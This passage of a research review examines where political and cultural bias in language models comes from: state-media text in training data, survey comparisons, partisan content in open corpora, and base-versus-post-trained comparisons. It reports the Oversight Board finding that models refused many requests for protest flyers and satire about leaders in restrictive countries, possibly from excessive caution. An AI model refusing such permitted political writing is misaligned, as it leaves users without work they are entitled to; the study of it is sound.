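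The best evidence on current models comes from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports that in October the company asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. A response counted as leaning towards China if it agreed with official positions, sided with government authority, or described the Chinese government in terms that a Western liberal democrat would consider positive. This standard is openly Western, and a reader in Beijing might use the same responses to measure an anti-China lean.

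Country of origin only partly explains the results. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes", while some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated official Chinese positions. Most of the models, including American ones, were more favorable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese than in English, which Ozerov notes fits a wider finding by Waight and colleagues about countries with little press freedom. The gap between languages was much larger in the Chinese models, so a maker's influence may be hard to see in a test that uses only English.

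Ozerov also told each model where it was deployed. Some gave answers more favorable to China when the prompt said that a company in mainland China was using them than when it said the company was American. One line in the system prompt can therefore make the same weights produce different politics in two products, which makes it difficult to certify a model once and for all.

Political assumptions can also surface when nobody has asked about politics. Ozerov found that some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted official Chinese terms for Taiwan into routine work. For *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate a recipe into the language of an unnamed "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour". The sensible reply is to ask which language the user means. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so more than the others, but the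 models often just picked one. All eight connected Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani with Russian, and Hebrew with Arabic, wherever their makers were based. Such a choice gives the user a guess about their country's enemies whatever its cause, but Gorovaia and colleagues warn against reading it as a political opinion, because it could simply reflect which languages appear together in the training data.

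### Comparisons with opinion surveys

Researchers also judge a model's opinions by comparing them with those of real people. Many use the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about subjects such as religion, family, work and government. Its latest wave has 259 questions, according to *Aligned but Flattened* (2026). *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early comparison in which the answers of five GPT models resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to local opinion in more than 70% of countries, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), but did not eliminate the gap.

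Those models are long out of date. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on 101 questions from the survey, in seven languages and 13 countries. The researchers measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each model's answer was from the distribution of local answers. With the unchanged English prompt, the models' answers were between 0.31 and 0.37 away. The table shows how much closer each model came when the researchers changed the prompt; negative numbers mean it moved further away.

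| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Model told to answer as a local person | Model asked to predict a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking in the local language changed the answers but rarely brought them closer to local opinion. This agrees with Amayuelas and colleagues, who found no link beyond chance between their pattern across languages and cultural values. It also undermines the common assumption that a model proficient in a language will reflect the views of its speakers. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested that assumption directly in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. In Google's Gemma models, greater proficiency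 in a language went with a closer match to local values, but this did not hold consistently in models from OpenAI or the Allen Institute.

The best results in the table come from asking the model for a prediction. A model that correctly predicts what most Egyptians would say about religion knows something about Egypt, but it may still assume something quite different when an Egyptian asks it for advice. The second column is closer to how a real product works, and the gains there are small.

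None of the four models could have reached a distance of zero on most questions, because Wedgwood and colleagues took only one answer per question and prompt, and a single answer can't match a divided public. If 62% of people answer yes and 38% no, a model that answers yes has a distance of 0.38. A distance of about 0.3 is therefore less alarming than it sounds, and the changes between columns are more informative than the distances.

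A deeper problem is that agreement with a survey may not be desirable. Suppose most people surveyed in a country think men have more right to a job than women. A model that agrees with them scores well, but a woman there who wants career advice might prefer one that doesn't agree. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on when a closer match is better. The survey's answers are also several years old, since the latest wave ended in 2022. *Aligned but Flattened* acknowledges concerns about how well the survey's samples represent each country.

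Finally, a questionnaire forces the model to choose from a list, and its choice can depend on how the options are presented. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. Neither change affects the meaning, but the models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. A study that used only one format might have reported that a model's answers resembled those of Germans, when reversing the options would have made them closer to those of Brazilians.

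Forcing a model to choose can also suggest a preference where there is none. Khan and colleagues re-examined an earlier study in which models had to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. The earlier study's main findings did not hold up when indifference was also an option. Khan and colleagues also found that a model's resemblance to a country on some cultural dimensions barely predicted its resemblance on others, so a short questionnaire can't support a claim that a model has the values of any nation.

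Newer models still have this problem. When Ozerov forced the models in the October test to answer yes or no, the results changed, sometimes substantially, and the models more often reasoned about what answer the tester expected. Free-form answers avoid this, but a human or automated judge has to interpret them and can introduce other errors. A pattern is more trustworthy if it appears in both formats, as the effect of asking about China in Chinese did. Ozerov first saw the smaller difference between Simplified and Traditional Chinese in multiple-choice answers, and it was much weaker in free-form ones.

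### From a pattern to its cause

Tests of this kind can show that a pattern exists and which models share it, but not what caused it. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about governments and leaders in ten countries or territories. Five of these places, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The models refused 34% of requests about those five and 14% of requests about the others. The board sent every request in English from Australia, where no such law applied.

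One possible explanation is that the companies gave in to foreign governments. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer, its response mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the king. But a model's stated reason is poor evidence of the real one. Some refusals cited a rule against criticising any named leader, yet the same models wrote the flyer when the leader was Donald Trump or King Charles III. The training data might also contain less mockery of the Thai king, because people in Thailand can go to prison for it. Or the companies might have trained their models to be careful whenever a user could get hurt. Responses that advised against joining a protest in a restrictive country often mentioned the danger to the protester. The Oversight Board concludes that it can't determine the cause and that there may be more than one.

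These explanations call for different remedies. If a government demanded the refusals, disclosure would help. If the cause is missing text, the developer needs other data. If it is excessive caution, the developer needs to change the post-training. All three would produce the same refusals, so asking more questions of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

Such tests also can't measure harm, because they don't involve users. If a model refuses to write a flyer for a Thai activist, she may get it from another model, write it herself or give up, but the refusal rate is the same in each case. LocQA shows that a model may answer 911 when someone asks in Spanish for the emergency number. Researchers would need records of what people asked and what they did next to learn whether this has hurt anyone in Spain, where the number is 112.

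## What open training data contains and how it relates to model opinions

Developers have published the training data for a small number of models, so researchers can search it for the source of a bias.

### Political text in three English corpora

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measures how much political text pre- and post-training data contains and which way that text leans. The revised version covers three families of open models: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. No pre-training dataset belongs to more than one family, so a lean that appears in all three can't come from a single shared dataset. However, the datasets are not fully separate, because all three developers used pages from Common Crawl.

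The researchers excluded code and mathematics, randomly sampled each corpus and kept only the English documents, leaving between 175,000 and 474,000 per pre-training corpus. Two language models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The researchers instructed the models to look for partisan vocabulary (such as "death tax" instead of "estate tax"), agreement with party positions, and one-sided coverage. "Left" meant Democratic or progressive and "right" meant Republican or conservative, so the labels describe American politics.

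| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, final phase of pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
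| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Most documents in the open training data have nothing to do with politics. Partisan text makes up 5.4% of the pre-training data on average and 2.5% of the post-training data. The partisan text in the post-training data is far more lopsided because right-leaning text almost disappears, while left-leaning text does not become more common. Some of the imbalance may come from examples that teach the model to be polite, since frequent topics in the post-training data have keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respect". These examples may teach a model to avoid demeaning people without teaching it a view on policy issues such as taxes.

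The labels are imperfect. On American news articles that people had already rated, the two models identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios could be higher than the table shows. They also gave a partisan label to 14% of the articles rated neutral. This error must be rarer on ordinary web pages, since only 6% of Dolma 3 got a partisan label. But about 94% of that corpus is neutral, so if the models mislabelled even 2% of the neutral documents, those would make up nearly a third of the partisan count.

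Ceron and colleagues also counted pages from 94 popular American news outlets whose political leaning they knew. In Dolma 3, 85% of the pages they could match came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker support than it seems, because 79% of the outlets on the list were left-leaning.

A ratio above 1 is a bias only if the two sides should get equal space, and the researchers don't endorse that standard. They point out that giving every opinion an equal chance could mean including defenses of Nazism. They want developers to document the composition of their data so that others can decide whether the data suits their purpose.

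### How closely the models' opinions match the data

Counting partisan documents doesn't show that a model absorbed their views. To compare the two, Ceron and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, label documents as supporting or opposing eight broad policies, such as more environmental protection or tighter limits on migration. The corpus then gets a score for each policy:

$$S = \frac{\text{supporting} - \text{opposing}}{\text{supporting} + \text{opposing}}$$

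RefinedWeb, for example, had 839 documents in favor of more environmental protection and 217 against, for a score of 622/1056, or 0.59.

The researchers measured the models' own opinions using 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. For example, agreeing that childcare should be free for at least three days a week counts as support for a larger welfare state. The researchers gave each model 72 versions of each statement, including negated and reversed ones, and sampled 30 answers to each version. These variations guard against a model that tends to agree with anything. The answers yield a score between −1 and 1 for each policy, which can be compared with the score for the training data.

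The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.88 across seven comparisons. Five of these compared versions of Olmo 3 with their own data, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.96. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia. Pythia's is not statistically distinguishable from zero, partly because Pythia often failed to give a usable answer. If each model family counted once, the average would be about 0.82.

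Each correlation also rests on only eight points, one per policy, so the margins of error are wide. Falcon 2's correlation is 0.88, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. The eight points are also less independent than they look. The researchers code four of the policies as left-wing and four as right-wing, so a corpus and a model that both lean mildly left on everything will both have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest. That is enough to produce a high correlation, so much of the 0.88 may reflect only that both lean left.

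A bigger problem is that the corpora resemble each other too closely for the correlation to identify a source. The scores of the four pre-training datasets correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and the Pile at 0.997. When two of the three correlations among three sets of scores are known, the third has to fall within certain limits:

$$r_{13} = r_{12}r_{23} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)}$$

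The correlation is 0.88 between Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, its training corpus, and 0.997 between RefinedWeb and the Pile, so the correlation between Falcon 2 and the Pile must be between 0.84 and 0.91. Falcon 2's opinions thus match a corpus it never trained on about as well as they match its own. The study therefore supports the conclusion that these models lean the same way as English web text in general.

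Ceron and colleagues say that they have not shown causation. In one sense the data must be responsible, at least for the opinions of base models, which have hardly anything else to learn them from. But the correlation doesn't show which documents matter, or whether doubling the amount of right-leaning text would change a model's opinions at all. A model might learn its politics mostly from the small partisan share of the data, or it might learn more from textbooks and forum posts labeled neutral.

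### Following Chinese state media into a model's answers

An influence is easier to trace when the text has a known author and distinctive wording. China's central government scripts many newspaper articles, and their phrases recur across the Chinese internet. Waight, Yang and colleagues used this in *State media control influences large language models* (2026) to examine whether a government can affect foreign companies' models just by controlling its own press.

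The ideal experiment would be to train a commercial model twice, once with the state's text and once without it, and compare the answers. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know how the companies train their models and couldn't afford to repeat the training. Waight and colleagues instead ran six studies, published together in *Nature* in May 2026, each testing one link between a government's control of the press and the answer a user sees.

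The study first compared two collections of articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl. One collection had about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and the other had about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". The comparison counted how many five-word sequences two documents had in common. For example, two documents that each contain 1,000 different sequences count as a match if they share at least 200. Two research assistants checked pairs just above this cut-off. One judged that 86% involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

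By this measure, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, match state-coordinated text. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share is up to 24%. The same method matches only 0.13% of the documents to Chinese Wikipedia. Most of the matched pages do not reprint whole articles. Only 12% come from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official websites would miss most of the copied text.

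This count covers only one public dataset, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorized the state's phrases. The researchers selected the 1,000 sequences of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each sequence and compared its continuation with the original, counting it as memorized if less than 40% of the characters differed. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as many as in a comparison set of phrases typical of the rest of the Chinese web. This comparison is demanding because the second set included boilerplate, such as disclaimers that an article represents only its author's views.

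Waight and colleagues estimated how predictable each kind of phrase was and found that the state's phrases were, if anything, harder to guess than the others, so the models probably didn't complete political slogans just because they were easy to guess. Whether the models learned the phrases from the originals or from foreign newspapers and forum posts that quoted them, the government's wording probably reached the training data. But a memorized phrase doesn't show that the model's opinions changed.

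The third study is the only one that deliberately changes the training data. The researchers took Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text, and continued pre-training separate versions of it on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, unscripted news from the same controlled press on similar topics and dates, or general web pages. They then gave every version the same training in English to answer questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers about China with those of a model that had not been trained on the Chinese documents.

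After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favorable answer to almost 80% of the questions when asked in Chinese. This figure measures how often its answers were more favorable, not by how much. Some of the differences may have been small, but they could also be large. For example, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 general web pages both answered that China is an autocracy, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is a democracy.

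All three sets of documents made the model more favorable to the Chinese government, so part of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. Scripted articles had the largest effect, exceeding even that of other news from the same press, which is the best evidence that the government's own wording matters. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese.

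The scripted articles were much more concentrated in this experiment than in commercial training. Llama 2 was trained on them one after another at the end of its pre-training, when new text tends to have the most influence, whereas in commercial training they are scattered among billions of other documents. The effect also shrank when the researchers translated the later question-answering examples into Chinese, and commercial models probably get a good deal of post-training in Chinese. A repeat with Llama 3.1, a newer model, gave similar results, but the articles were just as concentrated. The experiment shows that state-scripted text can shift a model's answers, but it does not measure how much such text has shifted ChatGPT's.

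### Signs of the same influence in commercial models

If state-scripted text affects Chinese answers more than English ones, commercial models should describe the Chinese government more favorably when asked in Chinese. To test this, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. The assistants judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favorable 75% of the time when the subject was China, and 53% of the time, close to chance, when it wasn't.

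A language model acting as judge found the same pattern in four commercial models, and it was stronger in the larger ones:

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet, 68.8% | Claude Opus, 88.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5, 72.6% | GPT-4o, 84.0% |

These are the shares of comparisons in which the answer to the question asked in Chinese was more favorable to China. Several of the models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese.

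The fifth study used questions from real people, because researchers who write their own may choose ones that nobody would ask. Some came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and others from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and the models again gave more favorable answers in Chinese. When people in WildChat used ChatGPT for Chinese politics, half of their requests were for text such as school essays or work documents, and 30% were for information or opinions. A slant can therefore end up in an essay whose readers have no reason to connect it with an AI model or a government. It would take a different kind of study to find out how often this happens and whether it changes anyone's mind.

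The gap between languages has other possible explanations. Ordinary people who write in Chinese may think better of their government than people who write about it in English. Censors also delete criticism, which would tilt the remaining text even if the government never scripted an article. Post-training could add to the gap, and other researchers have found geopolitical bias that arises then. The Llama experiment can separate scripted news from other Chinese text, but only in a small model. In the commercial models, all these influences are mixed together.

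Control over a developer is another way bias can enter a model. DeepSeek R1's answers were more favorable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions, in English as well as in Chinese. DeepSeek's choices in post-training or Chinese regulation might explain the gap, but a difference between languages can't, because the gap appeared in both.

The last study tested whether China is a special case by looking at 37 countries, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Norway. Each is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The researchers used this threshold because text in such a language comes largely from one country's writers. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with a ranking of press freedom. For countries with little press freedom, the models tended to give more favorable answers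 in the local language than in English. For countries with a free press, the local-language answers were about as favorable as the English ones or slightly less so, perhaps because newspapers that compete for readers publish more bad news.

The pattern held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison. It did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it isn't just that models give more positive answers in languages such as Turkmen. An article in Good Authority, a website about political science, reports the same relationship for a newer model, GPT-5.5, in 38 countries. But countries without a free press differ from countries such as Norway in many other ways. People there may avoid criticising the government even in private blogs, and a model trained on those blogs would show the same slant even if its training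 data included no newspapers.

Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the press best fits all six. Patriotic bloggers could explain the gap between Chinese and English answers, but they don't explain well why commercial models can complete the government's sentences. State-scripted text is therefore likely to be in these models' training data, and it plausibly makes their answers more favorable to the government. None of the six studies estimates how much of the gap between languages would remain if a developer removed that text.

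### State media in small languages

The researchers expect such influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language with little other text and few speakers abroad. A smaller study in their supplement, on vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries, suggests that public health agencies can influence models in the same way, so the influence need not involve propaganda.

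A dataset released in October 2026 shows which languages might be most exposed. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) define "state media" in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* as any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. They found these outlets' websites and extracted every page from them in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training datasets made from Common Crawl. The result is 118 million articles in 114 languages. They used an existing database of state media to identify which outlets have editorial independence and which are under government control.

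| Language | Share of all web pages that come from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

The share is only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. The Russian and Chinese governments publish a lot, but there is so much other text in those languages that the share stays low. A high share isn't necessarily a sign of propaganda, as Nynorsk and Hausa show. But roughly one in 17 Khmer pages comes from a government-controlled outlet, not counting copies on other sites.

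The two estimates for Chinese differ because other sites copy state media's text. Li and colleagues count only pages on the outlets' own websites and get 0.2%, while Waight and colleagues look for the wording wherever it appears and get 1.64%. The two figures use different datasets and definitions of state media, but the comparison suggests that the table understates how far state media's wording has spread. The table also doesn't measure influence. A model that answers a question in Khmer can draw on what it learned in English, so we can't infer from state media's 6.8% share of the Khmer text how much it shapes the answer.

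Li and colleagues report that controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to about 0.18%. Their share of state media pages rose most sharply after mid-2024, when many independent broadcasters stopped letting web crawlers copy their sites. Those broadcasters' pages disappeared from the data while most of the controlled outlets' pages stayed, so the balance shifted even though no developer chose to change it.

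The choice of labels also affects the trend. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. That year, the database changed the label of the American agency that runs Voice of America from "independent" to "controlled". With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

State media can also affect an answer without being in the training data, because many assistants search for documents before they reply. Li and colleagues tested this with questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, which Russian outlets say "rejoined" Russia and Ukrainian outlets say was annexed. They gave four models articles from the state media of the countries involved. When the articles came only from the country associated with the question's language, the answers moved towards that country's claims, and articles written in English for foreign readers had the strongest effect. Giving the models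 articles from all the claimants made their answers more consistent across languages, but the answers also agreed less often with Wikipedia. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may handle conflicting sources better. Tracing a slant in an assistant's answer about Crimea would still require knowing which documents it retrieved as well as what it learned in training.

### Why researchers can count only what is open

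All the counts in this section come from public datasets. Ceron and colleagues could compare every stage of training only for Olmo 3, because neither of the other two model families has published the data for a comparable assistant. For commercial models, the memorization test is a partial substitute for public data. If a model completes a distinctive phrase, the phrase was probably in its training data, but the test doesn't show how many copies there were. Failure to complete a phrase is very weak evidence that it was absent, because models can reproduce only a small part of their training data. One earlier estimate for GPT-J, an open model, was about 1%.

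Public web archives don't settle the matter either, because a developer might start from the same Common Crawl pages and then filter out the state media, train on some pages several times, or buy other Chinese text that changes the proportions. Models with public training data have few users compared with ChatGPT or Claude. Outsiders can't repeat the count that produced the 1.64% figure for either of those two, because their training data isn't public.

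## Comparisons of training stages: does bias come from the data or from later design?

Models' opinions resemble their training data, and Ceron and colleagues found this resemblance already present in most base models. Other researchers have concluded that bias mostly arises later. They ask a base model and the assistant built from it the same questions, and if only the assistant is biased, they attribute the bias to post-training. This comparison requires both sets of weights but not the training data.

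A base model continues text and may not answer the questions it is given, so a neutral score can mean either that the model has no bias or that the test failed to bring it out.

### Country preferences before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared base models and assistants from seven companies in the United States, France and China. They wrote 79 short scenarios about conflicts between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace. They filled in the country names using 28 pairs of countries and ran the test in English, French and Chinese.

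Each model had to say which country acted more justifiably, A or B, and separately which acted less justifiably. A model that favors China should choose it for one question and the other country for the opposite one. A model that merely prefers the letter A would give the same answer to both. The analysis uses the 31 scenarios in which the answers usually switched as they should, and averages over both orders of the countries. The score is

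$$\text{log-odds} = \log P(\text{China}) - \log P(\text{other country})$$

so zero means no preference. In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The assistant scored +2.91. Since $e^{2.91}$ is about 18, the assistant favored China by odds of about 18 to 1. Put as probabilities, its preference for China went from 46% to 95%.

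All three Western models moved against China after post-training, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training and usually follows the developer's country. The evidence that it follows the developer's country is thin. Six of the seven shifts fit that pattern, but if the direction of each shift were random, a split at least that lopsided would occur one time in eight. A test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives a stronger result (p = 0.032), but Qwen alone supplies more than a third of the total. It is also the only Chinese assistant that ended up clearly in favor of China. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests requests that would shift power from one country to another, also looked for a bias that follows the developer's country, but found that the bias had the same direction in American and Chinese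 models.

Two of the seven pairs are hard to interpret. The base version of GLM 4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored −1.47 and the assistant −0.10, which counts as a shift towards China even though the assistant is closer to neutral. Bladon and Bent suspect that Zhipu had already trained this "base" model on some instructions. The base version of the French model Mistral gave the letters A and B a combined probability of 0.04%, so its score depends on a tiny part of its predictions. Even the assistant gave the two letters only 9% in English. Without these two pairs, four of five models moved in the expected direction.

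All the models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the size of the bias depends on how the researchers ask. When the assistants could write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, Qwen's score fell from 2.91 to 0.84, or odds of about 2.3 to 1. GLM's fell from −0.10 to −2.47, so it looks neutral in one test and strongly opposed to China in the other.

Qwen's preference doesn't seem to rest only on facts about China. In a version with invented countries, it rated "Zhaodong" highest and "Bretherland" lowest, while Mistral put Bretherland at the top. Post-training could have produced this just by making the model favor whatever sounds Chinese, without mentioning any real dispute.

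The results in other languages fit the headline finding less well. All seven base models were slightly more favorable to China in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81. Switching to Chinese did not reliably shift the assistants more than it shifted the base models. This part of the bias may therefore come from pre-training, as the work on Chinese state media suggests. It could also come from the translations, which Claude produced for all the models.

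### Which countries come to mind

Post-training also seems to narrow the range of countries that a model mentions. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 open questions about culture, such as which traditional dances exist in an unnamed place. They translated these into 24 languages to produce CROQ, a dataset of 31,680 questions. They prompted each model to choose the place itself and used a second model to identify the countries in its answer.

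The researchers first tested eight assistants from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the model, 43% to 78% of the answers were about a country where the language of the question is official. Among the remaining answers, Japan came up most often in five models and the United States in two, and they tied in Gemini. The preference for Japan was strong in English, where the eight models mentioned it 2,893 times in 10,560 answers. So the American default that Mor-Lan and colleagues found for facts does not extend to every subject.

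To find out when this pattern arises, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked base models and assistants the English questions. They included Olmo models, whose developers also release the version produced by supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The table shows how evenly the answers were spread over countries, from 0 (every answer names the same country) to 1 (all countries come up equally often).

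| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Most of the concentration appears with the example answers, and later training does little to reverse it. The spread also narrowed in seven of eight pairs from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba. (The paper says it narrowed in every model, but in Google's Gemma 2 9B it rose from 0.70 to 0.71.) Some of the drop between the first two columns could come from the prompt, which the researchers reworded so that base models could complete it as a sentence.

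Even if all of it comes from post-training, the example answers need not mention Japan. Training a model to give one good answer can make its answers less varied, which can turn a mild preference into a strong one. Suppose a base model names Japan 20% of the time, the United States 20%, and each of 30 other countries 2%. If post-training in effect squares these shares and rescales them to total 100%, Japan and the United States get about 43% each, and the other 30 countries share 13%. Post-training would then have widened a lead that the two countries already had from the pre-training data.

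### Different example answers, different opinions

A better test of post-training is to vary its data and keep the base model the same. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama 3 base model separately on two popular sets of example answers, then asked each version about immigration. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the average probability of a neutral answer rose by 38 percentage points. After training on Alpaca, a synthetic set, neutrality hardly changed, but support for immigration rose by 15 points.

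The differences match the training data. On relevant topics, 72% of the answers in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Nobody designed either dataset to teach political views. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to decline to take sides. A developer who used WildChat only to teach a model to follow instructions would also have taught it that habit.

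Later training on standard preference pairs changed the models' positions very little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same position and differed in style. When the researchers made pairs in which the two answers took opposite positions, some training methods shifted the models' positions considerably. Which stage matters therefore depends on the data the developer uses at each stage.

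Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found a similar contrast in two related Olmo models. In the test, the model reads about a coin toss that decides whether the user will request a harmless or a harmful task, then predicts the result. Base models mostly treat the coin as fair. One of the Olmo assistants began to favor the harmless side when its developers trained it on preferences between chat answers. The other also went through preference training, but its pairs were about the quality of reasoning, and it showed no such tilt.

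### When the base model decides the direction

These experiments leave open how much the base model contributes. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by swapping post-training data between two models, a method they call cross-tuning. They examined 32 cognitive biases, which are errors of judgement known from human psychology. An example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, the two models scored as follows, on a scale from −1 to 1:

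| Model | Base | After its original post-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 0.04 | −0.32 |
| T5 11B | −0.03 | 0.50 |

Both base models look neutral and the finished models differ sharply, so comparing them before and after post-training would suggest that post-training caused the difference. Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on its own example answers and on the other's, three times each with different random seeds. Most models built on OLMo stayed negative and most built on T5 stayed positive, whichever answers they were trained on. Something in the base models therefore determined the direction of the bias, although the test had found almost no bias in them.

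To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. On average, two models with the same pre-trained base were 11% closer together than two with different bases, while two models with the same example answers were only 4% closer than two with different ones. Pre-training mattered more, but the groups overlapped a great deal, so neither factor comes close to determining a model's whole pattern of biases.

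To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of retraining the whole model, which might have preserved more of the base model's habits. That probably doesn't fully explain the result, because they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned. A bigger limitation is that OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as training data, so the result shows that the base model matters but can't isolate the effect of the web pages it was trained on. The tests also mostly concern reasoning and decisions, so the results may not apply to preferences between countries.

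The evidence about when a bias appears is more direct for social stereotypes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 intermediate versions of open models, comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to two sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. The model doesn't have to answer a question, so the test works equally well on base models and assistants.

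In a small OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose fastest during the first 7% of pre-training and changed little after that, even in post-training. The preference was stronger for pairs in which the stereotyped words occur together more often in the training data. Itzhak and colleagues would probably expect this, as would anyone who thinks a language model summarizes its training text.

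Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 base models that differ only in their training data. All had broadly similar stereotypes, and the effects of changing the data were hard to predict. Removing text from Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both benchmarks, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. None of these changes to the data removed the bias, so the conclusion that developers should correct it in pre-training seems too strong. The test also measures what text the model predicts, and an assistant can predict a stereotype in someone else's writing without repeating it when a user asks about Italians.

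Pre-training can also influence a model indirectly, through the reward model that developers often use in post-training. A reward model scores answers so that training can reinforce the better ones, and it is usually built from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, built reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma and trained them on identical preference data. As answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about individual goals, such as "success", while the Gemma versions favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The base models they were built from differ in the same way.

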